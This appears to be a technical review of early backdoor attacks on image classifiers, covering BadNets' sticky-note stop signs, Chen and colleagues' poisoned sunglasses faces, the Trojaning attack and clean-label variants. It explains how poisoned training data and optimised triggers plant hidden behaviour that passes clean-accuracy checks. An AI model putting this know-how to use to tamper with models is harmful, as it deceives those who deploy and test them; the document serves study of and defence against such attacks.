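# Backdoor attacks on image classifiers with sticker and sunglasses triggers: the early experiments and their assumptions

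## What a backdoor in an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what is in it, such as a stop sign, the digit 7, or a particular employee at a door. A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody plants in the classifier during training. The classifier gives an answer that the attacker picked beforehand when a chosen pattern is in the picture, and otherwise works as its owner expects. The pattern can be an ordinary object. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used a yellow sticky note on a stop sign, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used glasses on a face.

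The word "backdoor" comes from software security, where it means malicious code that lets in anyone who knows a secret, such as a password. A neural network is a very long list of numbers, so it has no such line of code to find. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now defines a *backdoor poisoning attack* as any tampering with training data that makes a model behave as the attacker chooses when an input follows a particular pattern.

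### How a classifier learns, and what the attacker adds

Write the classifier as a function $f_\theta$. Its input $x$ is an image, treated as a list of pixel values, and its output is one probability for each class; the class with the highest probability is the answer. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters, often millions of them, that determine how the function turns pixels into probabilities. Training means choosing $\theta$ with the help of images $x_i$ whose labels $y_i$ people have already supplied. A loss function $\ell$ gives a large number when the network assigns a low probability to the label on file, and the training program looks for parameters that make the total small:

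$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Finding the true minimum is intractable in general, so the program starts with some initial parameters and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction lowers the sum. It never checks whether a label is correct, because it has only the recorded labels.

In transfer learning, a developer takes a network that someone else has already trained, keeps the layers that detect edges and shapes, and retrains the last layers for a new task. This saves weeks of computing, but it also means that many people build on parameters that a stranger produced.

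A backdoor attacker makes two choices. One is the trigger, the pattern or object that will activate the backdoor (Chen and colleagues call it the key, and other authors speak of trojans and trojan triggers). The other is the target label $t$, the class that the network should output when the trigger is present. Let $T(x)$ be the image $x$ with the trigger in it, whether the attacker has edited it into the file or photographed a real object with the scene. A poisoned sample is then a pair $(T(x), t)$: a stop sign with a sticker, say, and the label "speed limit". Once such pairs are in the training set, the sum splits in two:

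$$\min_\theta \; \underbrace{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)}_{\text{ordinary pictures, true labels}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_j)),\, t\big)}_{\text{pictures with the trigger, target label}}$$

This is the same procedure as before, run on a different collection of pictures. The training program need not contain any malicious step.

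One network can make both sums small because they run over different pictures. A bare stop sign is labelled "stop" and a stop sign with the sticker is labelled "speed limit", so no picture has both labels. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary machine in which one network classifies the picture, a second detects only the trigger, and a final layer overrides the first network when the second detects the trigger. The attacker usually cannot deliver that machine because the customer prescribes the architecture. But a large network has spare parameters, and training can set them so that some units raise the target label's score when the trigger is present and stay inactive otherwise. Gu and colleagues point out that neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently.

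The two sums do conflict if the trigger also appears in clean pictures. If half the staff of a company wear the trigger sunglasses, for example, the first sum trains the classifier to label their faces with their own names, while the second trains it to give the same sort of picture the target label. Gu and colleagues avoided this in their experiments on handwritten digits by placing the trigger in a corner that is dark in every clean image.

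A handful of poisoned samples can affect training even among thousands of clean ones, because they can account for most of the loss. Suppose a training set has 9,900 clean pictures and 100 poisoned ones, and uses the common loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. Once the network has learned the clean task and gives $p = 0.99$ on clean pictures, each adds about 0.01 to the loss, for a total of roughly 100. If the trigger has no effect yet, and the network gives the target label $p = 0.01$ on the poisoned pictures, each adds 4.6, for a total of 460. The poisoned pictures are then 1% of the set but account for more than four fifths of the remaining loss, and the easiest way to reduce it is to learn the trigger, the one feature they share.

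### Three numbers, and what they can hide

The injection rate is the poisoned share of the training set, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the number of poisoned samples by the size of the original dataset, which hardly matters at 1% but does at 20%. Chen and colleagues mostly give only the number of poisoned samples.

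Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. The invented classifier has ten classes and a test set of 1,000 images, 100 from each class. If it classifies 950 correctly, its clean accuracy is 95%. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger added that the model assigns to the target label, excluding images that already belong to the target class. If the model assigns 873 of the remaining 900 images to the target label when the trigger is added, the attack success rate is 97%.

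Including those 100 images inflates the measured success rate. Suppose a network with no backdoor is also 95% accurate, has never seen the trigger, and is unaffected by it. If the sticker is put on all 1,000 test images, the network will still assign about 95 of the 100 images in the target class to that class. If its mistakes are spread evenly, it will also assign about five images from the other classes to the target class. That makes 100 in 1,000, a "success rate" of 10% even though the network has no backdoor. With $k$ equally common classes, this floor is $1/k$. The formula that Abbasi and colleagues print averages over the whole test set, including the target class, so it has this floor.

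Counting images that already belong to the target class makes little difference to a high attack success rate, but it can change what a low one means. If a defence brings the rate down to 10% on a ten-class task, the backdoor may be gone if those images were counted, or may still work on one image in ten if they were left out. The design of the early experiments mostly avoids this problem. In their main traffic-sign attack, Gu and colleagues counted only stop signs that the network took for speed limits. Chen and colleagues worked with 1,283 identities, so counting the target's own images would create a floor of less than 0.1%. They left out the target's own faces when they tested whether the wrong pair of glasses would also activate the backdoor. They also set a stricter bar for success, counting a prediction only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85.

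Accuracy on clean images does not reveal a backdoor. A customer may hold back some labelled images, run the delivered model on them and accept it if the accuracy reaches an agreed level. Those images do not contain the trigger, so the test measures only clean accuracy. A backdoored network and one without a backdoor can agree on every clean image and still give different answers when the sticker appears, so collecting more clean test images does not help. By contrast, Gu and colleagues note that a validation set would expose a cruder, earlier poisoning attack by Shen and others on collaborative training, in which 10% poisoned data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time.

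The customer also can't find the trigger by trying every possibility. A patch of four by four greyscale pixels has $256^{16}$ variants, about $3 \times 10^{38}$, even at a fixed position on the image. A backdoored network usually responds to near copies of its trigger too, which a smarter search can use, but accuracy on clean images doesn't show where to start.

### Glasses and stickers that fool an honest network

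Work on adversarial examples used stickers on stop signs and strange glasses before the backdoor papers did. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a normally trained network misclassifies it. The two attacks are easy to confuse because their props look alike.

*Accessorize to a Crime*, published by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues in October 2016, described eyeglass frames that make a face-recognition network identify the wearer as someone else. The attacker acts after training and cannot touch the training data, but she has full knowledge of the finished network. She takes photographs of herself and draws frames onto them digitally. An optimisation program then recolours the frames step by step until the network identifies her as her target. Extra terms in the objective favour smooth patches of colour and shades that a printer can reproduce. The program also shifts and tilts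 the frames slightly at each step so that the pattern still works when her head moves a little. The researchers printed the pattern for about 22 cents and stuck it onto real frames.

Three of the researchers wore the eyeglass frames indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera. In four of six pairings of wearer and target, the network misidentified the wearer as the target in at least about 88% of the photographs; in the other two, it did so in about 16%. One wearer had trouble even avoiding recognition by the smaller of the two networks. He was the only person in its training set who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues conjecture that the network had become likely to identify anyone wearing glasses as him. If they are right, the network had accidentally learned the kind of association that a backdoor attacker plants.

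In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) similarly attacked a road sign classifier (older papers cite the work under Evtimov's name). They too knew the network's parameters. Their program optimised a single pattern over many pictures of a stop sign, taken from different distances and angles and then randomly cropped and brightened. A mask confined the pattern to a few patches that could pass for graffiti. With black and white stickers on a real stop sign, their classifier for US signs labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 stationary test positions and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car driving towards it. A version shaped like the words "LOVE" and "HATE" succeeded in only two thirds of the stationary positions. A picture counted as a success only if the network had correctly classified the plain sign from the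 same distance and angle, so that errors caused by the viewpoint weren't attributed to the stickers.

The researchers obtained these figures from pictures they had cropped to the sign by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the average rate of "Speed Limit 45" answers fell to 70%. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, a reply from October 2017, considered object detectors, which must find the sign in the scene as well as name it. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the stickers did not fool the detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did work on detectors.

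In both studies the network is honest and the attacker computes a pattern to suit it. In symbols, with $r$ for the change to the picture, the attacker solves

$$\min_r \; \sum_x \ell\big(f_\theta(x + r),\, t\big)$$

with $\theta$ fixed, plus the terms for smoothness and printing. In a backdoor attack the pattern stays fixed and $\theta$ moves. The object can therefore be anything. Gu and colleagues observe that an attacker who is free to choose the trigger can choose a less noticeable one, and Chen and colleagues stress that their glasses are ordinary shop goods which different people can wear to the same effect, whereas Sharif and colleagues had to compute a new pair for each wearer. The price is access: the backdoor attacker must get at the data or the model before the victim puts it to use, while the adversarial attacker can start with a system that is already running.

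### The first papers, 2017 to early 2018

The backdoor papers came out within a few months of one another. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues had released the first version of their stop-sign work in July 2017. *BadNets* followed in August and cites that work, noting that the earlier attack assumes nobody has tampered with the network. In October, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) warned in *Neural Trojans* that a vendor could hide malicious functions in a network it sells. Another group, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017), released *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* as a Purdue University technical report the same year and presented it at the NDSS security conference in February 2018. Their attack draws on both the stop-sign work and the backdoor work, since it computes a trigger to suit an existing network and then retrains the network to respond to it.

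Chen and colleagues published in December 2017. They objected that *BadNets* and the Purdue report assumed too powerful an attacker, one who controls the model and, in *BadNets*, the training data too. They claimed to be the first to show that an attacker can create a backdoor that a physical object triggers by only adding some images to the training set, without touching the training process.

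## What the attacker is assumed to control

Chen and colleagues objected to the other two groups' threat models. A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, what he can change, and what he must leave unchanged to avoid being noticed. The three groups made different assumptions.

| Paper | Attacker | Knows | Can change | Must leave intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, *BadNets* | A firm that trains the network, or a publisher of trained networks | The architecture and the training data, but not the customer's own test images | Training images, labels, training settings, even the parameters directly | The architecture, and accuracy on the customer's test images |
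| Chen and colleagues | An insider on the victim's data team | Neither the network nor the existing training images | Only the training set, by adding a few labelled images | Accuracy on clean images, and the appearance of an ordinary dataset |
| Liu and colleagues, Trojaning attack | Someone who downloads a finished network, alters it and publishes it again | Every parameter of the network, but no training or test data | The parameters, by retraining | The architecture, and normal behaviour when the trigger is absent |

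In *BadNets*, the customer specifies the network's layers, their sizes and the functions that connect them, and gets back a list of parameters. She also requires a certain accuracy on images she has held back, which may be set by a service contract or by the performance of a simpler network she trained in-house. The attacker can train the network however he likes. Gu and colleagues illustrate how many people relied on cloud providers by mentioning that the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached its ceiling of $144 an hour two days before the 2017 deadline of NIPS, the largest machine-learning conference. This is good evidence that researchers rented hardware, but weaker evidence that they let somebody else do the training, since customers who rent a machine normally run their own programs on it.

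Chen and colleagues reason that companies usually have their own staff label images, so one dishonest or compromised employee is enough to carry out the attack. This attacker knows nothing about the network and has seen none of the other training images, but must know the label of the person he wants to impersonate. To simulate an attacker who hasn't seen the training images, the researchers split their face dataset into separate parts for training, making the poisoned samples and testing.

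Chen and colleagues call these assumptions strictly weaker than those of the earlier attacks. They are right about the knowledge required, but the access required is harder to rank. The insider must work for the victim and be able to assign labels, whereas the attacker in the Trojaning paper only has to download a public model and have a victim use the altered copy. Liu and colleagues reasoned that people willingly publish trained networks but usually keep the training data private. Chen and colleagues thought it would be difficult to get hold of a victim's model and doubted that a backdoor planted in one would survive retraining. Which attacker is more realistic depends on whether the victim builds a network or downloads one.

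### The Trojaning attack

Liu and colleagues demonstrated their attack on VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network with 38 layers. They first fixed the trigger's shape and position, for instance a small area in the shape of the Apple logo. Then they chose a neuron, one of the network's internal units, that this area could strongly influence. Many neurons barely respond to it, so they picked the one whose connections to the preceding layer had the largest total absolute weight. In one comparison, their procedure raised the value of a neuron chosen this way to 107 but left an arbitrarily picked neuron at zero.

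The trigger's colours come out of a calculation. Let $a_n(x)$ be the value of the chosen neuron for a picture $x$, and $v$ the high value that the attacker wants it to reach. The program starts with random pixels inside the outline and repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \; M \odot \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(v - a_n(x)\big)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $M$ is a mask, equal to 1 inside the outline and 0 elsewhere. Only the pixels of the trigger change, and they change in whichever direction excites the neuron more. The result is a patch of odd colours to which the unaltered network already reacts strongly, though not yet by naming the target.

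The attacker must retrain the network to connect the neuron to the target label, but he has no training faces, so he reconstructs some. The program starts from an average of many public face photographs and adjusts the pixels until the network classifies the image as person B with high confidence. It then does the same for every other person the network can identify. The pictures seldom resemble the people, but they work as substitutes in training. Each picture goes into the new training set twice, once unaltered under the name of the person it stands for and once with the trigger added under the target's name. The attacker retrains only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output.

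In an earlier attempt, Liu and colleagues left out the reconstructed faces and continued training the network on public photographs of strangers with the trigger added. The altered network assigned 99% of strangers with the trigger to the target, but only 36% of the people it had originally learned to recognise, because the small changes in the parameters could not override what it had learned about them.

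With the reconstructed faces and a logo-shaped trigger covering 7% of the image, the attack succeeded on 95.5% of pictures from the network's original dataset and 100% of faces from outside it. The outside faces are the easier test because the original network made no strong prediction for them. Clean accuracy was 75.4%, 2.6 percentage points below that of the unaltered network. The whole attack ran on a laptop. Computing the trigger took less than 13 minutes and retraining took less than four hours. Reconstructing the faces took the longest, at 5,000 minutes (about three and a half days) in the paper's timings, although its text gives a total of no more than one day for the whole attack.

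The attacker can choose the trigger's shape and position but not its colours, so a plain sticky note or a pair of glasses from a shop would not work. Liu and colleagues also tried an arbitrary logo, this time assuming access to part of the training data. They searched for neurons that responded to the logo and strengthened their links to the output. Clean accuracy fell to 65%, and the attack success rate was no higher than 64%. They explain that an arbitrary logo affects a great many neurons, but each only slightly. They added their face triggers directly to image files and used a billboard in a driving simulator as the trigger for a steering network, so neither trigger had to be captured by a real camera.

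### Networks from strangers

*BadNets* and the Trojaning attack are only a danger if people use networks of uncertain origin. To see whether they do, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained networks (Caffe was a widely used program for building them). The Zoo was a wiki page listing 39 models, mostly for recognising images. Each entry typically led to a short description with a download link and a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it.

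An attacker could edit the wiki and point an entry to his own model, with a matching hash. He could also break into the server that stored the file, or swap the file on its way to a user whose connection was unencrypted. In those two cases the hash would no longer match. Caffe's download script checked the hash, but people who downloaded the file by hand might not have.

Gu and colleagues found that the file for a model named Network in Network did not match its published hash. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspect that the model's author updated the file and forgot to update the hash. Another 22 model descriptions had no hash to check. Because scripts could convert Caffe models for use in TensorFlow, Keras and other frameworks, a bad model could have spread well beyond Caffe's users.

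*BadNets* recommends getting networks from trusted sources, through secure downloads and with digital signatures. A signature proves who published a file and that it arrived unchanged, but it doesn't help when the publisher is the attacker, which is the main case *BadNets* considers. Users would then need someone to examine the network itself, and Liu and colleagues noted in their 2018 conference slides that no mechanism existed for validating shared networks. A high test score doesn't show that a network is safe either. By adding a public dataset to the retraining, Liu and colleagues made a backdoored version of the image classifier VGG16 that scored 2.7 points higher than the original on that dataset. They did not upload it, but they point out that users who compare models by such scores would have preferred it.

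Reusing a network usually means changing it, which may remove the backdoor. A weakened backdoor survived when Gu and colleagues retrained their American sign classifier for Swedish signs. Liu and colleagues took a backdoored network for guessing ages and retrained its last two layers to tell men from women. The retrained network was right on 76.2% of plain faces, about the same as a network derived from a clean original. With the trigger, it was right 56.0% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the network derived from a clean original. In both experiments, the new classes didn't include the original target label, so the trigger could cause mistakes but couldn't force a particular answer.

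The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, describes methods that work backwards from a finished network to a possible trigger. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied distillation, a form of reuse in which a user trains a second, often smaller network to reproduce the outputs of the first. They put a patch trigger of the *BadNets* type into a large network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The attack success rate was 99.1% in that network and 0.11% in a smaller network distilled from it on clean pictures, roughly the rate expected by chance with a thousand classes.

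The second network learns only from the first network's answers to clean pictures, which never trigger the backdoor. Distillation therefore removes the early kind of backdoor, though that is not its purpose. But Lee and colleagues designed a newer kind, based on patterns that already occur in ordinary pictures, that still worked more than 96% of the time in the same smaller network.

### Faces under the wrong name

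The insider described by Chen and colleagues needs the least knowledge but runs the greatest risk of discovery, because he has to leave the poisoned images in the victim's own files. A customer who buys a network from a dishonest trainer never sees them. The insider's images show various people in the same sunglasses, all labeled with one employee's name. Attacks like this, in which the label visibly contradicts the image, are called dirty-label attacks.

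The attacker's risk of being caught depends on how people check the training data. Chen and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned samples in a training set of about 600,000 images. If a supervisor looks at 1,000 images drawn at random, the chance that any are poisoned is about 8%. But the dataset covers 1,283 people, with fewer than 500 pictures each on average, so a supervisor who opens the target's folder would see the wrong person in roughly one picture in ten.

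Chen and colleagues did try to make the trigger itself harder to see. In one version of the attack, the glasses in the training images were nearly transparent. Each pixel of the glasses was a mixture,

$$0.2 \times \text{glasses} + 0.8 \times \text{face},$$

and the glasses appeared at full strength only when the attacker used the backdoor. This hides the glasses, but the face under them still belongs to somebody other than the person named on the label. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, made this objection to all the poisoning attacks before theirs. Whether or not the trigger is visible, they argued, a person who compares images with labels can find the poisoned samples, and so can another classifier run over the data beforehand.

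Their remedy was a clean-label attack, in which every label is correct. The attacker alters only pictures that belong to the target class, and the network is supposed to learn that the alteration is a sign of that class. This is hard to achieve because the network can classify most of these pictures correctly without the trigger. It can reduce its loss on a 3 labeled 3 by using the shape of the digit, so it has little need to learn the trigger, whereas on a 7 labeled 3 it can reduce its loss only by using the trigger.

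For handwritten digits, the researchers used a faint brightness ramp across the whole picture, rising from zero at the left edge to 30 (out of 255) at the right. When they added it to 20% of the 2s in the training set, 77% of the other digits were classified as 2s if they carried the ramp. With 4 as the target, the same share gave only 23%. Altering 40% raised the rates to 85% for 2 and 69% for 4, and a stronger ramp at test time raised them to 97% and 92%. Below 20%, the attack quickly became less effective. With a faint wave pattern on German traffic signs, the network also learned the trigger, but in many cases its classification changed only when the pattern was considerably stronger than in training. The averages for signs overstate the attack's success because they cover only the seven classes on which it worked best.

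Barni and colleagues contrast the 20–40% of the target class that they corrupted with the 1–4% of samples that was enough for an attack with false labels. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because 20–40% of one digit out of ten is only 2–4% of the whole training set. A more serious limitation for sticker attacks is that the trigger covers the entire image, so it has to be added to the image file and cannot come from a physical object.

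*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, AAAI 2026) tested a simple physical clean-label attack, in which the attacker photographs the target wearing the trigger, labels the pictures truthfully and adds them to the training set. The attack success rate was 0.0% with both sunglasses and a fake beard, because the network could already recognise the target by his face.

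Their own method leaves the object out of the training pictures altogether. The attacker takes photographs of one person, the future impostor, wearing the sunglasses. He then picks about 10% of the target's pictures and works out tiny changes to their pixels. He chooses these changes so that a network trained on the altered pictures moves in the same direction as it would if someone had added the impostor's photographs under the target's name. In the most successful of three versions, the quantity to minimise is

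$$1 - \cos\big(g_{\text{altered}},\; g_{\text{mislabelled}}\big)$$

where each $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which a set of pictures pushes the parameters during training. When the cosine of the angle between the two directions is close to 1, the altered pictures do the work of mislabelled ones, yet each still shows the right person under the right name.

Dao and colleagues tested this on two collections of photographs. One has 12,675 ordinary pictures of 100 people, plus 9,790 pictures of ten volunteers with seven different accessories. The other has 14,081 ordinary pictures of 46 animal species, plus 1,406 pictures of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. In each attack they altered 26 to 30 training pictures, less than 0.3% of the training set. The victim took a network that someone else had trained, then retrained all of its layers. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points.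 The attack success rates below are averages over three runs.

| Object in the scene | Intended mistake | Mislabelled photographs | Altered pictures, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | One person taken for another | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard | One person taken for another | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | Cat taken for a koala | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Phone | Cat taken for a red panda | 56.4% | 61.5% |

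The attacker therefore does not need false labels. The clean-label attack on animals appears to have an advantage, but the difference here is within the variation between runs. It is clearer when the victim retrains only the last layer (87.1% against 77.9% for the phone). All the success rates for altered pictures may be somewhat too high, because half of the photographs used to measure success were also used to compute the alterations.

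The pictures are also less certain to escape notice. The figures in the table come from a version that lets each colour value shift by up to 16 steps out of 255. Dao and colleagues say that this kind of hard limit often leaves visible noise on faces, so they developed a smoother version, which worked about equally well on the animals.

The attacker also needs to know more than Chen and colleagues allowed theirs to know. He must have the training data, be able to edit pictures of the target that are already in it, and know the victim's architecture. In a test with the tennis ball, alterations computed for one architecture succeeded 81.5% of the time on that architecture and at most 0.4% of the time on three others. Alterations computed for all four at once succeeded between 87% and 94% of the time on three of the architectures and 37% of the time on the fourth. But the victim's architecture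 was always among the four, so the test did not measure how well these alterations would work on an unfamiliar one.

### A sticker in plain view

Even if nobody inspects the training data, somebody may see the trigger in the street. *FRBAT*, another 2026 AAAI paper, by Wu, Liu and colleagues, points out that the attacker has to put a sticker on a road sign before the target car arrives, and that anyone can see it in the meantime. If a passer-by or a road worker peels it off, the backdoor in the car's software is useless for that attack.

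Wu and colleagues support this argument about what people might do with an illustration, but give no data on how long stickers last. A passer-by might remove a sticky note just to tidy up, without suspecting a backdoor. On the other hand, many road signs carry old stickers that nobody has removed, and a sticker put up minutes before the victim passes is unlikely to be removed in time. The objection is strongest when the attacker cannot predict when the victim will pass. Wu and colleagues propose solving this with a marking that stays invisible until the attacker activates it.

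Glasses avoid most of this difficulty, because the attacker brings them and puts them on at the door. A guard or receptionist may be watching there, but would see the trigger only while it is in use. Purple sunglasses might well attract attention indoors, but the black-framed reading glasses that Chen and colleagues also used probably would not.

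## The sticky note on the stop sign

*BadNets* begins with handwritten digits, which Gu and colleagues call a toy problem, and then moves to road signs. They started with digits because it is easy to see what a small network does with small pictures.

### One bright pixel

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals stored as 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. Gu and colleagues used an ordinary digit-recognition network, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and did not change its design. A convolutional layer slides a set of filters, which are small grids of weights (5 by 5 here), across the image. Each filter produces a high value wherever the pixels beneath it match its weights. The fully connected layers combine these values to classify the digit. When trained without a backdoor, the network classified 99.5% of the digits correctly.

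BadNets tested two digital triggers in the bottom right corner of the image, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. To poison the training set, the researchers copied randomly chosen images, added the trigger to the copies, and gave them the attacker's labels, leaving the originals in the set. In some runs the training error did not converge until they changed the size of each adjustment to the network or the number of images processed before it. Those changes require control over the training process, which a dishonest training firm has but an insider who only adds images does not.

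In the single-target attack, the attacker wants the network to classify images of one chosen digit as another when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 such pairs of digits. With the single pixel as the trigger, the error on clean images ranged from 0.45% to 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the network without a backdoor. The least successful attack, which turned 1s into 5s, failed on 0.09% of triggered images.

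In the all-to-all attack, the network should label every triggered digit as the next one up, a 3 as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. This is more demanding, because the network must still recognise the digit to give the label the attacker wants. In the short workshop version of the paper, Gu and colleagues report an error of 0.56% on triggered images for this attack, with the pattern as the trigger. The error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than that of the network trained without a backdoor. Both networks had their highest error rate on 9s, the backdoored one with or without the trigger. Many of the attack's failures may therefore be ordinary misclassifications of the digit rather than missed triggers.

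Gu and colleagues also tested training sets in which 10%, 33% and 50% of the samples were poisoned. A larger share lowered the error on triggered images and raised it on clean ones, though neither error rate went far above 1%. They stress that the attack works with "only" 10%, the smallest share they report. Chen and colleagues needed a far smaller share, about 50 images in 600,000.

### Stickers pasted into road scenes

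For the road signs, Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, an object detector with three parts. A convolutional network turns the picture into a map of features, a second network proposes boxes that might contain a sign, and a third classifies the sign in each box, if any. They trained it on 8,612 pictures of American signs, labeled with the position and type of each sign.

The detector distinguishes only three broad classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads* (Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, 2014), which Gu and colleagues cite for the dataset, uses the same three classes and groups all speed limits together. The attacker's target label is therefore "speed-limit sign", with no speed specified. A car would need a further step to determine the limit, and Gu and colleagues did not test what that step would output for a stop sign.

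They used three triggers: a plain yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and sat near the bottom of the sign. Their program used the recorded box around each sign to position and size the sticker. The box did not record which way the sign was facing, so the pasted sticker did not turn with the sign. The stickers must also have varied greatly in sharpness, because signs in UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, which Møgelmose and colleagues extended, range from 6 by 6 pixels to 167 by 168. A sticker one tenth as wide as its sign would be about 17 pixels across on the largest sign and less than one pixel on the smallest.

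According to the workshop version, the researchers pasted the yellow square onto every stop sign in the training set. They don't give an overall injection rate for the road signs. For each sticker, they trained two backdoored networks, one meant to classify stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs and the other meant to give any sign with the sticker a random wrong label.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
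|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stop signs, correct | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Plain speed-limit signs, correct | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Plain warning signs, correct | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average over plain signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Stickered stop signs taken for speed limits | not reported | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The detectors recognise only about nine plain signs in ten, so the triggers work about as reliably as the detectors do. A sticker might confuse any detector, so it matters how often the honest network mistakes stickered stop signs for speed limits. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg reported that figure only later, in the notes to their published code, which describe a second set of networks with a slightly different split between training and test pictures. In that set, the honest network mistook fewer than 1.5% of stickered stop signs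 for speed limits, while the backdoored networks mistook 90.9% to 92.1%.

### What the average accuracy hides

With the yellow square, average clean accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the network would pass a customer's test. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 5.4 points with the yellow square and by 12 with the bomb. These drops are hard to see in the average because it gives more weight to the more common classes. All four averages in the table fit a test set in which about 30% of the signs are stop signs, a little over 20% are speed-limit signs and nearly half are warning signs. The yellow-square network did better on warning signs than the network without a backdoor, which offset most of its losses on the other signs.

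A customer who required 85% accuracy in every class would have accepted the clean network and rejected all three backdoored ones. The attack may damage its target class, since the network has to learn that some red octagons count as speed-limit signs, but that class was also difficult to begin with. The older detector that Møgelmose and colleagues tested found 93.6% of stop signs but only 47.7% of speed-limit signs, which have no distinctive shape or colour.

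The second set of networks does not support this explanation. Accuracy on speed-limit signs was 83.3% for the honest network, 82.1% for the yellow-square network and 84.1% for both the bomb and flower networks. The honest network, which had no backdoor, scored five points lower on this class than its counterpart in the first set. The drops in the original table may therefore be due more to the choice of pictures and chance variation in training than to the backdoor. This variation would also make a class-by-class test hard to use as a defence, because a customer would have to know quite precisely what an honest network should score.

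The random-label attack had a larger effect on clean accuracy. With the yellow square as the trigger, average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, a drop Gu and colleagues call marginal. The backdoored network classified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for a network without the backdoor. The square alone lowers accuracy by eight points, and by almost 16 on speed-limit signs, because it covers part of the sign, and the backdoor accounts for the other 80.7 points.

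The 1.3% accuracy is also far below chance. If the sticker had only stopped the network from recognising the sign, so that it guessed among the three classes, it would still have been right about a third of the time. To be wrong so consistently, the network must recognise the sign and then give a different label. It learned to do this from the stickered training images, whose labels were always wrong but otherwise random.

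(The table for this attack gives the honest network 87.8% on plain stop signs instead of 89.7%. Both tables give the same overall average, and it fits the higher figure, so the lower one is probably a copying mistake.)

### One photograph

All of these success rates come from digital triggers. To test a physical trigger, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They mention "the photographs" in a footnote, but report the result for only one.

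The 95% is the probability that the network assigned to its answer for this picture, not the trigger's success rate, which can't be determined from a single photograph. A trigger that worked in half of all photographs would still have an even chance of working in the first. Gu and colleagues do not report how far away the camera was, how the network classified the same sign without the note, or how the honest network classified it with the note. They also never put a bomb or flower sticker on a real sign. Eykholt and colleagues, in contrast, tested their stickers from many viewpoints.

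The photograph does show that a real piece of paper under real light activated the backdoor at least once. The only triggers in the training images were squares that a program had pasted in, with uniform colour and clean edges, so the network could have learned to detect traces of the editing. In the longer journal version of 2019, Gu and colleagues call this the first physical demonstration of a backdoor attack on traffic sign detection, which is a fair description. But they also write that it verifies that the networks "reliably" misclassify stop signs, and their only evidence of reliability comes from the pasted stickers.

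Distance alone could make a difference. Linköping University's *Traffic Signs Dataset* contains Swedish road scenes from a dashboard camera. At 30 metres, a 90 cm sign is about 50 pixels wide in these images, and a 7.6 cm Post-it note would be about four pixels wide.

### Where the backdoor sits in the network

Gu and colleagues examined how their networks recognised the trigger. In the digit networks, they displayed the first-layer filters as images and found some that appeared to be dedicated to detecting the bright pixel or pattern. They identified these filters by eye and did not test whether removing them disabled the backdoor.

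They found no such filters in the sign networks. They suggest that because signs, and therefore stickers, appear in the pictures at many sizes and angles, the network may build its sticker detector gradually over several layers. This explanation makes sense for size but is odd for angle, since they had not been able to turn the pasted stickers to match the signs. Another possible reason is that their published code starts from a network already trained on ImageNet. Its first layer would already respond to edges and patches of colour, which may be enough to detect a yellow square.

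The trigger did show up in the last convolutional layer. For each neuron $n$ there, Gu and colleagues compared the average activation on pictures with and without the sticker. If $a_n(x)$ is the neuron's activation for picture $x$, $T(x)$ is the same picture with the trigger, and $N$ is the number of pictures, the difference is

$$d_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(a_n(T(x)) - a_n(x)\big).$$

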